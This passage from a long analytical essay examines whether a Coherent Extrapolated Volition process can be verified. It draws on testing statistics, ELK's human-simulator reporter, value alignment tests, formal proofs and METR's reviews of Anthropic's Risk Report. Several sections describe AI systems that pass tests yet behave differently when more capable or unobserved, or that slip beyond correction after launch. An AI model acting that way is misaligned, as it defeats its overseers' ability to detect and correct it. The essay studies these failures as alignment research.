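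| Cases with known answers | No, if each case involves one person | Only if some cases involve unusual people | No |
| Relations between outputs | Yes | No | No |
| Historical backtests | No | No, if they compare averages | Possibly |
| Predictions of individuals | No | Yes | Not over one year |
| A second team's process | Probably | Not if both teams fill gaps in the same way | Possibly |

The fading process is the hardest to catch because its error is tiny over any period the builders can observe. Suppose they measure concern for strangers by charitable giving, which averages £10 per person. After a year, the process predicts 10 pence too little. If its errors for individual people have a standard deviation of £10, the builders would need about 78,000 participants for an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. A backtest from 1800 to 2000 would be more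 promising, since the error would remove 87% of people's concern over that period, but it would require a measure of how much people in 1800 cared about strangers.

Planting errors would help if the builders happened to include a fading process. They would then see that their tests miss it and could look for better ones.

### What passing is worth

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that builders can already check some of what CEV depends on, but not its output. They want AI to aim for competence, within limits set by accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, instead of for what people want. Researchers can test accuracy with forecasting scores, and competence by results agreed beforehand, such as whether a business plan leads to a viable business. CEV needs both, because it can't work out what people would want if they knew more unless it gets the facts right. But researchers have no comparable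 standard for checking its conclusion about what humanity would want.

Kazeev and Phan treat this as a reason to choose a different goal. Builders who still prefer CEV could use it to decide what to test first, since a process that is bad at forecasting or medicine is unlikely to be good at extrapolating people. These checks still require some value judgements. Kazeev and Phan acknowledge that someone scoring educational advice would have to choose whether to measure its effect on earnings, autonomy or civic life.

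These tests can therefore refute a process. One clear failure is enough, provided that a correct process really would have passed. How much a pass should raise confidence depends on how many flawed processes would also pass. Suppose that 10% of the builders' designs are correct, that correct designs pass every test, and that a fraction q of flawed designs pass too. The chance that a design which passes is correct is then

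0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9q).

If a design starts with a 10% chance of being correct, passing a test that half of flawed designs also pass raises that chance to only 18%. The chance rises to 53% if a tenth of flawed designs pass, and to 92% if one in a hundred does. Five independent tests that each catch half of the flawed designs would together let through one flawed design in 32 and raise the chance to 78%.

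But if a fifth of the flawed designs resemble the fading process and pass every test of these kinds, q cannot fall below 0.2. The chance that the builders' design is correct then stays below 36%, no matter how many of these tests they run.

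## Why a flawed process can pass every test

The fading process at least goes slightly wrong from the first year. Other errors might not appear in the tests at all but be enormous everywhere else.

Suppose a program should return whatever number you give it, and you can check it only on the whole numbers from 1 to 10. One program returns n. Another returns

n + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3) … (n − 10).

For every whole number from 1 to 10, one of the brackets is zero, so the whole product is zero and the two programs agree. Given 11, the correct program returns 11 and the other returns 3,628,811. No amount of testing on the first ten numbers would show which program is correct.

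Extrapolation processes can differ in the same way. People can check a process's answers to some questions, such as which box Fred wants, but not to others. Two processes may agree on every checkable question and disagree on the rest, so any test that compares their checkable answers will give both the same result. Builders who thought the correct process three times as likely as its flawed double before the tests should still think so afterwards. CEV is meant for the questions people can't check, since they don't need a superintelligence to learn that Fred wants the diamond.

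Needless complexity is a reason to reject a theory even if it fits every observation so far. Physicists ignore a theory that fits the evidence but predicts that gravity will stop next week for this reason, and the second program above looks contrived for the same reason. Builders could sensibly hope that a reasonably simple process that passes every test is correct if the truth about what people want were also the simplest account of them, but there is a good argument that it isn't.

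### One behaviour, many values

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an observer who tries to infer a person's values from their actions. Because people make mistakes, the observer has to work out both the person's reward function, which scores each action in each situation by how much the person values it, and their planner, which is all the reasoning, good and bad, that turns those values into actions. The observer sees only the actions, and these don't determine the reward function and planner, just as knowing that two numbers multiply to 12 doesn't determine the numbers.

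Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any behaviour if combined with a suitable planner, because you can always choose a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the person values.

Here is everything an observer knows about Fred, in two lines:

1. Faced with two closed boxes, he asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B.
2. Faced with two open boxes, he takes the one with a diamond in it.

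Most people would conclude that Fred wants diamonds and was wrong about box A. But several other explanations fit both lines just as well.

| What Fred values | How he chooses | Which closed box a helper should give him |
|---|---|---|
| Diamonds | Sensibly, but he wrongly believes the diamond is in box A | B |
| Asking for box A when the boxes are closed, and taking the diamond when they are open | Perfectly | A |
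| Nothing | By habit | Either |
| Doing anything except what he does | As badly as possible | B |
| Not having diamonds | As badly as possible, with the same false belief about box A | A |

The three middle rows follow Armstrong and Mindermann's recipe for explaining any behaviour. The last row is the sensible explanation with both Fred's values and his way of choosing reversed.

Watching Fred longer wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes the observer knows what he would do in every possible situation. Asking him wouldn't help either. His answers are also behaviour, and a man who always acts against his own values might well misreport them.

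Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation, doesn't pick out the sensible row. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation has to reproduce everything Fred does, so it can't be much shorter than a bare description of his behaviour. The habit explanation adds to that description only that he values nothing, so it is among the simplest available. The last row is about as simple as the first, since it adds little more than two minus signs, but an AI that believed it would try to give Fred the opposite of what he wants.

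The sensible explanation is probably longer than the habit one because it has to describe Fred's mistakes in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's values and errors would need to include the size of each such effect. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture. They also admit that simplicity depends on the programming language, since somebody could design one in which the sensible explanation is a single character. In any ordinary language, though, two minus signs add little length to an explanation.

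An AI can't avoid the problem by being cautious. Armstrong and Mindermann, drawing on earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues, point out that whatever the AI does, some reward function compatible with Fred's behaviour makes its choice at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think this is hopeless. People judge one another's mistakes every day and often agree, so they must share some assumptions about what others are likely to value and what counts as an error. The two researchers call these "normative assumptions". An AI can't derive them from observation alone, so its builders have to supply them.

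A complete readout of Fred's brain would give a CEV process more evidence than his behaviour alone. The readout might show that Fred believes the diamond is in box A, which would count against the habit explanation. But the process would still need a rule for deciding which parts of his brain express his values and which interfere with them. Fred's hatred of Steve drives his actions as directly as any of his values do, and somebody had to decide that his moral objection to acting on that hatred should take priority.

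Test cases with known answers do rule out the strange explanations of Fred. A tester who expects the process to give Fred box B in the first case and the diamond in the second will reject every row except the sensible one. This works because the tester already assumes that Fred wants diamonds. Such tests can show that a process matches its builders' assumptions where they have any, but not which assumptions are built into it for cases where people haven't settled what counts as a mistake. For example, if fifty years of further thought led Fred to give up his friends, some people would say he had become wiser and others that something had gone wrong with him.

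### A process that imitates its builders

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a more specific version of the problem from machine learning, in which an AI protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI's predictor works out what the camera will show if the AI takes a given series of actions, and people say which of the predicted videos they like. The AI may find a plan that lets a thief take the diamond but keeps the camera showing it.

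The designers therefore add a "reporter", which uses the predictor's internal workings to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. They train it on simple scenarios where people can be sure what happened. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce. The "direct translator" finds the diamond's location in the predictor's model of the world and puts it into ordinary language. The "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from watching the video.

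People draw the right conclusions in all the training scenarios, so the two reporters give the same answers and get the same scores. Their answers differ only when something happens that people can't detect. If a thief has taken the diamond and fooled the camera, the translator reports that it is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe.

Christiano and colleagues think training could plausibly produce an honest reporter, because the predictor has already worked out what happened, and translating this may be the most natural way to answer. But they worry that the training scores don't determine whether the designers get the honest reporter or the simulator. If the people who label the training scenarios ever make a mistake, the simulator scores higher than the honest reporter, because it makes the same mistake.

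The equivalent for CEV would be a process that returns its builders' beliefs about what people would want, instead of what people would actually want. The builders couldn't detect this flaw by testing the process on questions with known answers, because the "known" answers are the ones they believe. Where those beliefs are wrong, the flawed process would score higher than a correct one. For example, if the test were Yudkowsky's imagined list of ten rights, a process that imitated him would get full marks, and a correct one would lose marks wherever the list was wrong. Builders who chose the higher-scoring process would then be giving an AI their own opinions to enforce, which CEV was meant to avoid.

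It is surprisingly hard to train the reporter in a way that rules out the simulator. More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on them, since a sufficiently sophisticated plan might fool every camera. Another idea is to reward reporters whose answers change more when the predictor's internal state changes, because a simulator's answers don't depend on details that people couldn't see. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that fit the video, then answer as if it were real. Its answers would vary a great deal but wouldn't reveal where the diamond was.

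Similarly, a test might reverse one of Fred's deepest convictions and check whether his extrapolated wishes change. A process could pass by changing its output whenever its input changed, even if the new output had little to do with what Fred would want.

The vault is also an easier case than CEV, because whether it holds a diamond is a plain fact that someone could check by going in.

### When a few questions are enough

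A very short test can sometimes rule out every flawed candidate. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) set out in *Value Alignment Verification* to design a "driver's test" that a person could give any robot to check whether it shares their values. They count a robot as aligned with a person if everything it does is the best choice under that person's reward function.

In one of their examples, a robot crosses a small island made of squares. The person gives 50 points for the green square at the end of the route and takes off 1 point for each white square and 50 for each blue square, which is water. A tester needs only two questions, rather than having to check what the robot would do from every square. The tester asks whether the robot would rather go to the green square than cross more white ones, and whether it would rather cross white squares than blue ones, putting each question as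 a choice between two particular routes. Any robot that acts rationally on its own scores for the three colours and makes both choices correctly will take a best route from everywhere on the island, even if its scores differ from the person's.

The method starts by comparing a best move from each square with a worse one. Each move leads to a different expected total of green, white and blue squares, with squares that come later in the route counting for less. Let d be the list of differences between the two totals, and let w be the robot's list of scores for the three colours. The comparison comes out right for the robot if

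w · d > 0,

which means multiplying each difference by the robot's score for that colour and adding up the results. A robot that satisfies every such inequality is aligned. Most of the inequalities follow from a few of the others, so the tester can leave them out. On the island, only two remain.

Brown and colleagues also prove that two environments are enough to check approximate alignment across infinitely many others, if testers can build any environment and see everything the robot would do in it. This holds when all the environments contain the same possible states and the person scores those states the same way in each.

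These guarantees depend on assumptions that CEV mostly doesn't satisfy.

| Assumption | Does it hold for CEV? |
|---|---|
| The robot always does what is best by some reward function | Perhaps for the finished AI, but a buggy extrapolation process may follow different rules in different cases |
| The person and the robot describe situations by the same features, and value each situation by a weighted sum of them | Doubtful, because long-distance wishes may depend on things that nobody now understands |
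| The tester knows the right reward function, or can approximate it | No, because finding it is the purpose of CEV |
| The robot's answers reveal its real preferences | Partly, because builders can read the code but may not be able to interpret what the system has learned |
| The tester can specify all the states that the guarantee covers | No, because the future may contain situations that nobody has thought of |

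The third row describes the worst problem. When people can't write down their reward function, Brown and colleagues' method infers it from their choices between pairs of outcomes. They tried it in a driving simulator. When a simulated person with a known reward function made the choices, the best tests classified every candidate correctly, and one of them needed only six questions. In a small pilot where real people made the choices, the test was 72% accurate. Even a perfect version would capture only what people prefer now, while CEV is about what they would prefer after a great deal of change.

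Brown and colleagues defend the second assumption by pointing out that the features can be as complicated as necessary and that a neural network could learn them. Some robots can also detect when their features don't explain a person's behavior, and ask about the missing ones. That would help with features the person can explain.

If the tester gives up the first assumption and can only watch what the robot does, no finite number of observations can prove that it is aligned. A robot that picks its moves at random, like the potted plant, could pass a test of any length by luck. For CEV, a greater worry is a process that behaves perfectly on the squares the tester checks and disastrously on the others.

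Tests are more informative when builders already know something about how the process works. Suppose they knew that each simulated person's concern for strangers changed by the same percentage every year. They could then calculate the other forty-nine years from an accurate measurement of the first, and catch a process in which that concern fades. If the percentage could change without warning in the thirtieth year, they couldn't rely on the first year to predict the later ones. The builders would have to study the program itself to learn which was true.

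### What a clean record is worth

Statisticians have a simple way to calculate how much a series of successes proves. If a process fails on a fraction p of cases, the chance that it gets through n randomly chosen cases without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

When a process passes all n of its tests, people say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 3/n, because a process with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. That limit is about 0.3% after 1,000 tests and about three in a million after a million tests.

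That is impressive for most purposes, but some require much more. Ricky Butler and George Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) is about programs whose failure could kill people, such as those that control aircraft. The target for such a program might be fewer than one failure in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, testers would need three billion hours without a failure to show this, or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies at once would still take about 340 years.

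Butler and Finelli also considered running several separately written versions of a program together. If the versions failed independently, their combined failure rate could be extremely low. But Knight and Leveson's programs did not fail independently, and showing independence in other programs would take an impractical amount of testing when failures are so rare.

Aircraft testers at least know what a crash looks like, and can make their tests resemble real flights. The 3/n rule holds only if the test cases are a random sample of the cases that matter. A poll of a million Norwegians could predict a Norwegian election precisely but be useless for predicting one in Brazil. The second program at the start of this section would pass a million random tests on the numbers from 1 to 10, so its failure rate on those numbers is almost certainly below three in a million, but it fails on every larger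 whole number.

Builders of CEV can test it only on questions whose answers they can check. After a million successes, they could be very confident about how it handles everyday choices but have learned little about how it handles wishes that no one alive would understand. A failure rate is also an awkward measure for a machine they may launch only once, because it counts every error equally. A process that gets a million small questions right but is wrong about whether humanity should continue to exist would have a very low failure rate.

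### Systems that change after the test

A process may also answer the same question differently once it becomes more capable. Arbital uses the term "context disaster" for a design that behaves well while its developers are working on it but badly when it is smarter or has more options. Suppose somebody builds an AI to make people smile. While it is weak, the best it can do is tell jokes, which pleases everyone. When it is powerful enough, it finds it can get more smiles by paralysing people's faces in the right position. The AI had the same goal all along and didn't need to deceive anyone during the tests.

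An extrapolation process could go wrong in this way if it treated what Fred would want as whatever he would accept after hearing the most persuasive arguments available. At first, the most persuasive argument it can find might be that the diamond is in box B. A much more capable version might find arguments that would persuade Fred of almost anything. The process would then pass its early tests and fail later, even though nobody had changed its code.

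A seed AI changes its own code, so some of the tests it has passed were run on earlier versions. The builders could repeat the tests after every increase in capability, which would be well worth doing and would probably catch errors that grow gradually. But it wouldn't catch an error that appears only after launch, when the AI makes its largest improvements and people may no longer be able to correct it.

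AI companies already have to make a less extreme version of this judgement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, partly because of the company's experience with earlier models. The report also lists ways it could be wrong. For example, a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and misalignment that appears only in certain contexts might be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects. More generally, a system that can recognise a test may behave differently during it, so the result is weaker evidence of how the system behaves the rest of the time.

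In October, three researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

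Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR had much more access for a second review in November, which covered the danger of AI speeding up AI research instead. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

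Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was low mainly because AI capabilities were limited. That reason would not apply to CEV, which would need an AI powerful enough to determine humanity's future.

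## Proving the process correct instead of testing it

Proof appeals to builders because it can cover cases they could never test. For example, the two programs that agree on every whole number from 1 to 10 differ on every larger one. Anyone who can do algebra can show this without running them, because the extra product in the second program is never zero above 10.

TheOtherDave tentatively guessed that CEV's supporters think the builders should develop the process in a way that lets them know it is correct, which computer scientists call correctness by construction. In their view, people should then trust the process's account of what they want over their own. The case for that trust depends on how sure this method can make people that the process is correct.

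### What Yudkowsky and MIRI hoped for

In 2004, Yudkowsky asked for less than a proof. He wrote that the programmers must try their best to be perfect but do not need to be, since they can tinker with the initial dynamic for years. He did not intend to trust any design until he saw that it worked, and then only to the extent that he saw it. Tests would count as evidence under this standard.

He gave proof a more definite role in the AI's changes to itself. In a 2005 mailing-list comment, he pointed out that if the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. By contrast, someone who makes ten thousand independent judgements, each with a 99.99% chance of being right, has only a 37% chance of getting them all right.

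*Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), published by MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute), reproduces the comment. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the piece, explains that the staff tried to avoid phrases like "provably Friendly" because people so often hear them as a 100% guarantee. He thought Yudkowsky probably meant proofs about the AI's internal structure, not about its behaviour in the physical world. Perhaps only the top layer of its control system would be simple enough for a formal proof. MIRI's message was "If we prove it correct, it might work", and that an unproved AI definitely won't. The second claim seems too strong, since an unproved process could be right by luck. The first is much more modest than the view TheOtherDave reconstructed.

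Yudkowsky also saw that an AI could be proven to keep the wrong goal. His 2004 essay lists several ways to wipe out the human species. In one, a programmer builds an AI that preserves its goal through every self-improvement with about 100% probability, but doesn't understand enough to choose a goal that does what the programmer thinks it does. Yudkowsky considered it relatively straightforward, in theory, to keep a goal fixed, and thought the hard part was finding a kind of goal that didn't kill everyone.

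### What a proof has to connect

A proof of correctness needs a formal specification, a mathematical model of the machine that runs the program, and a derivation showing that the program always meets the specification on that machine.

The sign error in the muddle process makes a small example. Let s be the strength of someone's opposition to a proposal and m its muddle, from 0 to 1. The code gives the opposition a weight of

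s × (1 − m).

The specification requires that more muddle never increase the weight. The weight is s × (1 − m), where s is strength and m is muddle. If m rises by d, the weight changes by −sd, which is never positive because neither s nor d is negative. This proves the requirement for every possible strength and muddle. With the wrong sign, the weight would be s × (1 + m) and would change by +sd, so the proof would fail.

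Even when the derivation is sound, the builders' model of the machine can be wrong. Jon Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls* gave a proof of binary search, which finds an entry in a sorted list by repeatedly looking in the middle. To find the middle, the program adds the positions of the two ends and halves the result. In 2006, Joshua Bloch reported that his own version for the Java language, modelled on Bentley's, had contained a bug for about nine years. The sum could exceed the largest number that fits in the space provided, about 2.1 billion, and become negative. The proof didn't cover this case because it treated the positions as ordinary whole numbers, which have no upper limit.

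An extrapolation process would need a far larger model of its machine. Building that model is a familiar kind of engineering, but there is no established method for writing the specification.

### Three attempts to write the goal down

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) was an early attempt. "Indirect normativity" is Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way to work out what is good, instead of telling it. Christiano believed his formalisation was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, though he did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

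erabinov (2023), in *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, describes how it works. The builders make a mathematical model of one person's brain and specify an environment where that person can spend centuries thinking about what is good. The AI's utility function is whatever function the person comes up with. Nobody has to run the simulation to define it. In the same way, "the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰" is an exact number, though nobody can count that far.

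Mathematicians can estimate how many primes there are below a given number, and they have proved limits on how wrong the estimate can be. An AI could likewise estimate, without running centuries of thought, what the person would conclude, but nobody has proved a comparable limit on its error. Builders could therefore define the goal exactly and still have no proof that their AI comes close to it.

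erabinov's main objection is that the builders would make ethical choices while believing they were only making technical ones. People are less charitable when they are hungry, so perhaps the simulated person should never be hungry. But people may care about others' suffering partly because they can suffer themselves, so perhaps the person should know hunger and make no decisions until after lunch. The builders would also have to choose how long the simulation lasts. erabinov observes that people have thought about right and wrong for thousands of years, and asks who has strong intuitions about the length of a simulation.

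The definition also doesn't fully specify how an AI should act. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the value of a possible world as how good the writer would judge it after an idealised process of reflection. An AI would have to choose the action with the best expected value, but the definition doesn't explain how to work out what would happen if the AI took a given action. Arbital proposes delegating that question to the AI as well.

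June Ku's project MetaEthical.AI is more ambitious. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* presents a goal written as a program in setlX, a language based on set theory. Ku assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world, including the adult human brains in it. The program searches for the set of beliefs, preferences and decision rules that best describes each brain. A good description has to match the brain's causal structure, compress its behaviour, and be charitable, meaning that it portrays the person as reasonably rational.

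Charity is meant to solve the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified, that simplicity alone would not rule out the Fred who does everything by habit. It is a normative assumption in their sense, written as code. Ku had to decide how much weight to give it, and no theorem shows that the decision is right.

The program then considers ways each person might develop, and gives more weight to those that better satisfy the person's own standards for making decisions. Finally, it combines everyone's resulting values. Ku prefers this to Christiano's method because a simulation of a whole person includes the person's biases, and centuries in a strange environment might drive the person subtly insane. Extracting only the good reasoning avoids both problems. But it requires a correct theory of which reasoning is good, and one reader liked Christiano's version because it assumes less about ethics.

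Ku remarks that code for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on a real one. About 42% of the procedures, generally the easier ones, had an automated test. Writing the tests had uncovered more bugs, most of them minor, and Ku expected many more in the untested parts.

Proving the program correct is awkward because the program is itself the specification. A programmer can check a payroll program against the contract, but Ku's code can be checked only against what Ku meant. In *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, Ku suggests using the code's theory of meaning to check whether our concept of "ought" matches the code's ethical theory. A mismatch would be more informative than a match, because a mistaken theory of meaning might misread our concept in just the way that makes it fit. Ku would add other checks, such as having the AI show its work and seeing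 how well it solves unrelated philosophical problems.

The third attempt is QACI, short for "question-answer counterfactual interval". A person receives a computer file containing a question and later saves a second file containing an answer. The AI's goal depends on what the second file would have contained if the first had held a different question, such as a request for a good way to score the AI's possible actions. The answer is a piece of mathematics that scores them. This answer can include further questions to the same person, so a short interval can grow into a very long reflection. *The QACI alignment plan*, an index of writing on the proposal, includes posts on using it to implement CEV.

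In *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, Leake and Persson set out the mathematics, which they believe has most of the critical details. The central problem is to find two files inside a mathematical description of the universe. Their formula covers all the programs that might extract one of them, the question file, from the world and replace it with another, and it gives more weight to simple, fast programs. According to *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, the extraction would return "garbage" the vast majority of the time when applied to other possible worlds. The hope is that the cases where it works outweigh the noise.

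Someone elsewhere in the universe could plant a copy of the file to capture the AI's goal, so Leake and Persson's formula favors the copy nearest in time. They assume the answers can be signed in a way that the AI cannot imitate by any means. They have not settled how to combine the scores from different guesses about where the files are, which is a large gap given what the wrong bargaining rule did to the parliament. They suggest a simple average, or perhaps a bargaining rule that makes threats less effective, and use a special notation to mark the choice as uncertain.

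All three proposals define the goal exactly enough for people to criticise it in detail, which is an improvement on "if we knew more". But none includes a proof that the person who reflects, or the theory used to interpret them, arrives at what humanity would want.

### True theorems about the wrong thing

Cryptographers have long known that a system can meet its specification and still not do what people need. MIRI's example is an encryption system that Michael Rabin published in 1979. He proved that anyone able to decrypt its messages efficiently could also factor a large number, which mathematicians believe is extremely hard. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that the system becomes much easier to break if an attacker can trick the owner into decrypting a message of the attacker's choice.

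For example, when n is 77, the system encrypts a number by squaring it and keeping the remainder after dividing by 77. The attacker picks 9, squares it to get 81, and asks the owner to decrypt the remainder, 4. The owner could answer 2, 9, 68 or 75, because the squares of all four leave a remainder of 4. If the owner answers 2, the attacker subtracts it from 9 and gets 7, a factor of 77. With a large n, the attacker needs one more easy step and succeeds about half the time.

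Rabin correctly proved that decrypting is as hard as factoring, and the attack uses the same reasoning as his proof. The key's owner can already decrypt, and the attacker uses the owner's decryptions to factor the public key.

Proofs can also be wrong. In 2007, Boldyreva and colleagues published a new kind of digital signature with a proof that it was secure. Two years later, Hwang and colleagues showed that it was easy to break, and the error was in a four-page proof. Machine checking largely prevents such errors, but it can't show that a specification includes everything people care about. MIRI thought this would be much harder for a friendly AI than for an encryption system, because it involves a lot of philosophy, which humans are notoriously bad at.

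Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs. Each system keeps copies of the same data on several computers, which is hard to get right. The researchers read the code, tested it with faulty networks and disks, and found 16 bugs. The last column of the table adds an invented counterpart for CEV.

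| Where the bugs were | Number | Example | Counterpart in CEV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network and disks | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in pieces | A brain scanner that passes on half of Fred's beliefs |
| Tools used for the verification | 3 | The checker could accept incorrect programs | A checker that accepts the sign error |
| Specification | 2 | A server could carry out the same request twice | A bargaining rule that lets 1% of people take everything |
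| The verified protocols | 0 | None | The steps of the extrapolation that the proof covers |

Fonseca and colleagues found no errors in the protocols, the rules by which the computers agree with one another, even though they searched specifically for them and spent more than eight months on the study. Mature systems without proofs have many such errors. The proofs therefore seem to have worked very well on the parts they covered, though the study covered only three research prototypes and the exact proportions may not carry over to other software.

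The bugs were in components at the edges of the systems. These components typically had only a few hundred lines of code, while the systems had between 20,000 and 54,000. The developers had assumed, for example, that the network would never deliver the same packet twice. As a result, a reader using one system could see the reply to a message but find that the message itself had reverted to an older version.

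Fonseca and colleagues then built tests for those edges, and the tests could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Builders of CEV could similarly prove the rule for combining wishes and save their tests for the scanner, for instance by checking whether the beliefs a volunteer reports appear in the data.

### A process that has to learn

A proof about the rule for combining wishes would cover only a small part of CEV. Yudkowsky thought anyone who tried to write the process with ordinary programming skills would be "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless", and he always spoke instead of choosing and *teaching* an intelligent AI to extrapolate people's wishes.

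If the AI learns from examples what "knew more" means, the trained system itself may be the only complete statement of that meaning. The builders would then have no separate definition to prove the system correct against. They could prove that the training program follows its instructions, but this would not prove what the system had learned.

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro reject such resignation as too pessimistic. They expect researchers to work out what happens inside neural networks and turn it into formal descriptions that people can reason about. If this succeeded, builders could read their AI's definition of "knew more", which would help a lot, but they would still have to decide whether they agreed with it.

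Others would build the proof around a model of the world. *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023), which Dalrymple wrote for ARIA, a British government research funder, makes the case for this approach. It predicts that people will eventually be able to build mathematical models, open to human inspection, of all the physical and social conditions that human flourishing depends on. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and others, describes the complete scheme. A world model predicts what the AI's actions would do, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier supplies a proof that the AI satisfies the specification according to the model.

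Andrew Dickson is sceptical. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, he argues that people always treat predictions of how real-world systems will perform as estimates, not guarantees. He thinks advocates of these schemes are promising guarantees. A guarantee that a DNA synthesis machine will never produce a dangerous pathogen is much more interesting than an estimate that it will do so 1% of the time.

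One commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* was enthusiastic about proofs but thought the plans to use them for AI safety were wildly unrealistic. A program can carry a proof that it will never run two motors in opposite directions at once. It is much harder to prove that a program won't trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database through a series of innocent-looking requests, because the specification would have to describe everything in the world that might break.

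In his replies, Omohundro defended the narrower goal of protecting infrastructure against hostile AI, using hardware and software designed from the start so that people could verify them. An untrusted AI could submit a design along with a proof that it met certain goals, and a simple, trusted program would check the proof. This seems achievable for a lock or a chip. When another commenter asked whether he meant to prove that something like a human brain would always act safely, which would first require a definition of "safe", he answered that his focus was the infrastructure.

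CEV partly avoids the commenter's objection because its specification wouldn't have to list everything that might break. People would presumably not want their databases destroyed, and the process should discover that. The whole difficulty then lies in defining what people would want. That would be hard for a world model too, since it would have to predict how billions of people would change one another's minds. The commenters could not even agree on whether someone who had never seen water freeze could work out how it does from physicists' best theories.

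### Cheaper proofs

Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems as well as someone with a PhD by 2026, and he believed this would "open the floodgates" for safety. AI has since done considerably better. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts how Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s, on 23 November. Both proofs came with versions for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step is valid.

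The theorem is about two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables give many more terms, but the two quantities still differ only in the signs of those terms. The determinant of a large table can be computed quickly. The new proofs show that no method using additions and multiplications can compute the permanent quickly, because the number of operations must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

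A wrong sign in the Lean version would have replaced a hard problem with an easy one. People can rule out such a mistake by comparing the statement with the definition in a textbook. They can't do this for CEV, because no textbook has an agreed definition of "had grown up farther together". Lean will reject every invalid proof step an AI tries, but it can't detect a bad definition of what people want, so it doesn't help the AI choose a specification.

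Easily produced proofs could still help people choose a specification by showing them what it implies. Cederborg's objection to the parliament takes only a few lines of algebra, yet people overlooked it for years. Builders could ask an AI to prove or refute thousands of statements about a draft specification, such as "no group of 1% can claim more than 1% of the future". People could then judge short answers instead of an entire civilisation. Somebody would have to think of the right statements, though, and people might misjudge the answers. If an AI proved, unprompted, that everyone will wear watermelons on their feet, the builders would again face the problem TheOtherDave raised.

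### The proof against the watermelons

TheOtherDave also guessed that people should then accept the watermelons. That depends on how confident they were beforehand, and the proof can't make them more confident in the process than they are in its specification. If they think there is a 70% chance that the specification means what they intended, even a flawless proof leaves them at most 70% confident in the process, unless a wrong specification happens to give the right answer.

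Suppose, to invent one more figure, that a flawed process is a hundred times as likely as a correct one to recommend watermelons.

| Confidence before seeing the output | Confidence after seeing the watermelons |
|---|---|
| 70% | 2% |
| 99% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 91% |

Suppose the process gives a strange instruction, such as to buy watermelons. Builders who were 99.9% confident beforehand that the process was correct should probably follow it. Those who were 70% confident should look for a bug, even though they have a proof. Gwern's *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* quotes a reversal of Sherlock Holmes's rule: once you have eliminated the impossible, whatever remains is often less likely than a mistake in one of your impossibility proofs.

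## Leaving error-finding to the process or to other AIs

Builders who suspect a bug but can't find it could leave the search to something more capable than themselves. The extrapolation process might find the bug, since it is supposed to be able to replace itself with something better. Alternatively, other AIs might examine the process from outside.

### A process that improves itself

The initial dynamic is supposed to find its own replacement. In the most general form of the instruction, Yudkowsky would tell it to write code that humanity wants to run, and the AI would then run that code instead. He thought of this as a built-in escape hatch, since the rules would change in advance if people would predictably scream at the results later.

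This would fix some bugs. The muddle process gives muddled wishes extra weight because of a sign error, but it still models each person correctly. Nearly all of the simulated people would presumably want the error fixed, and when almost everyone agrees, it hardly matters how the process weights them.

The fading process is harder to repair. Its simulated people slowly lose their concern for strangers, and after fifty years those same people decide whether anything is wrong. They might notice that they care less than they used to, but regard this as growing up. The successor they asked for could make the loss permanent.

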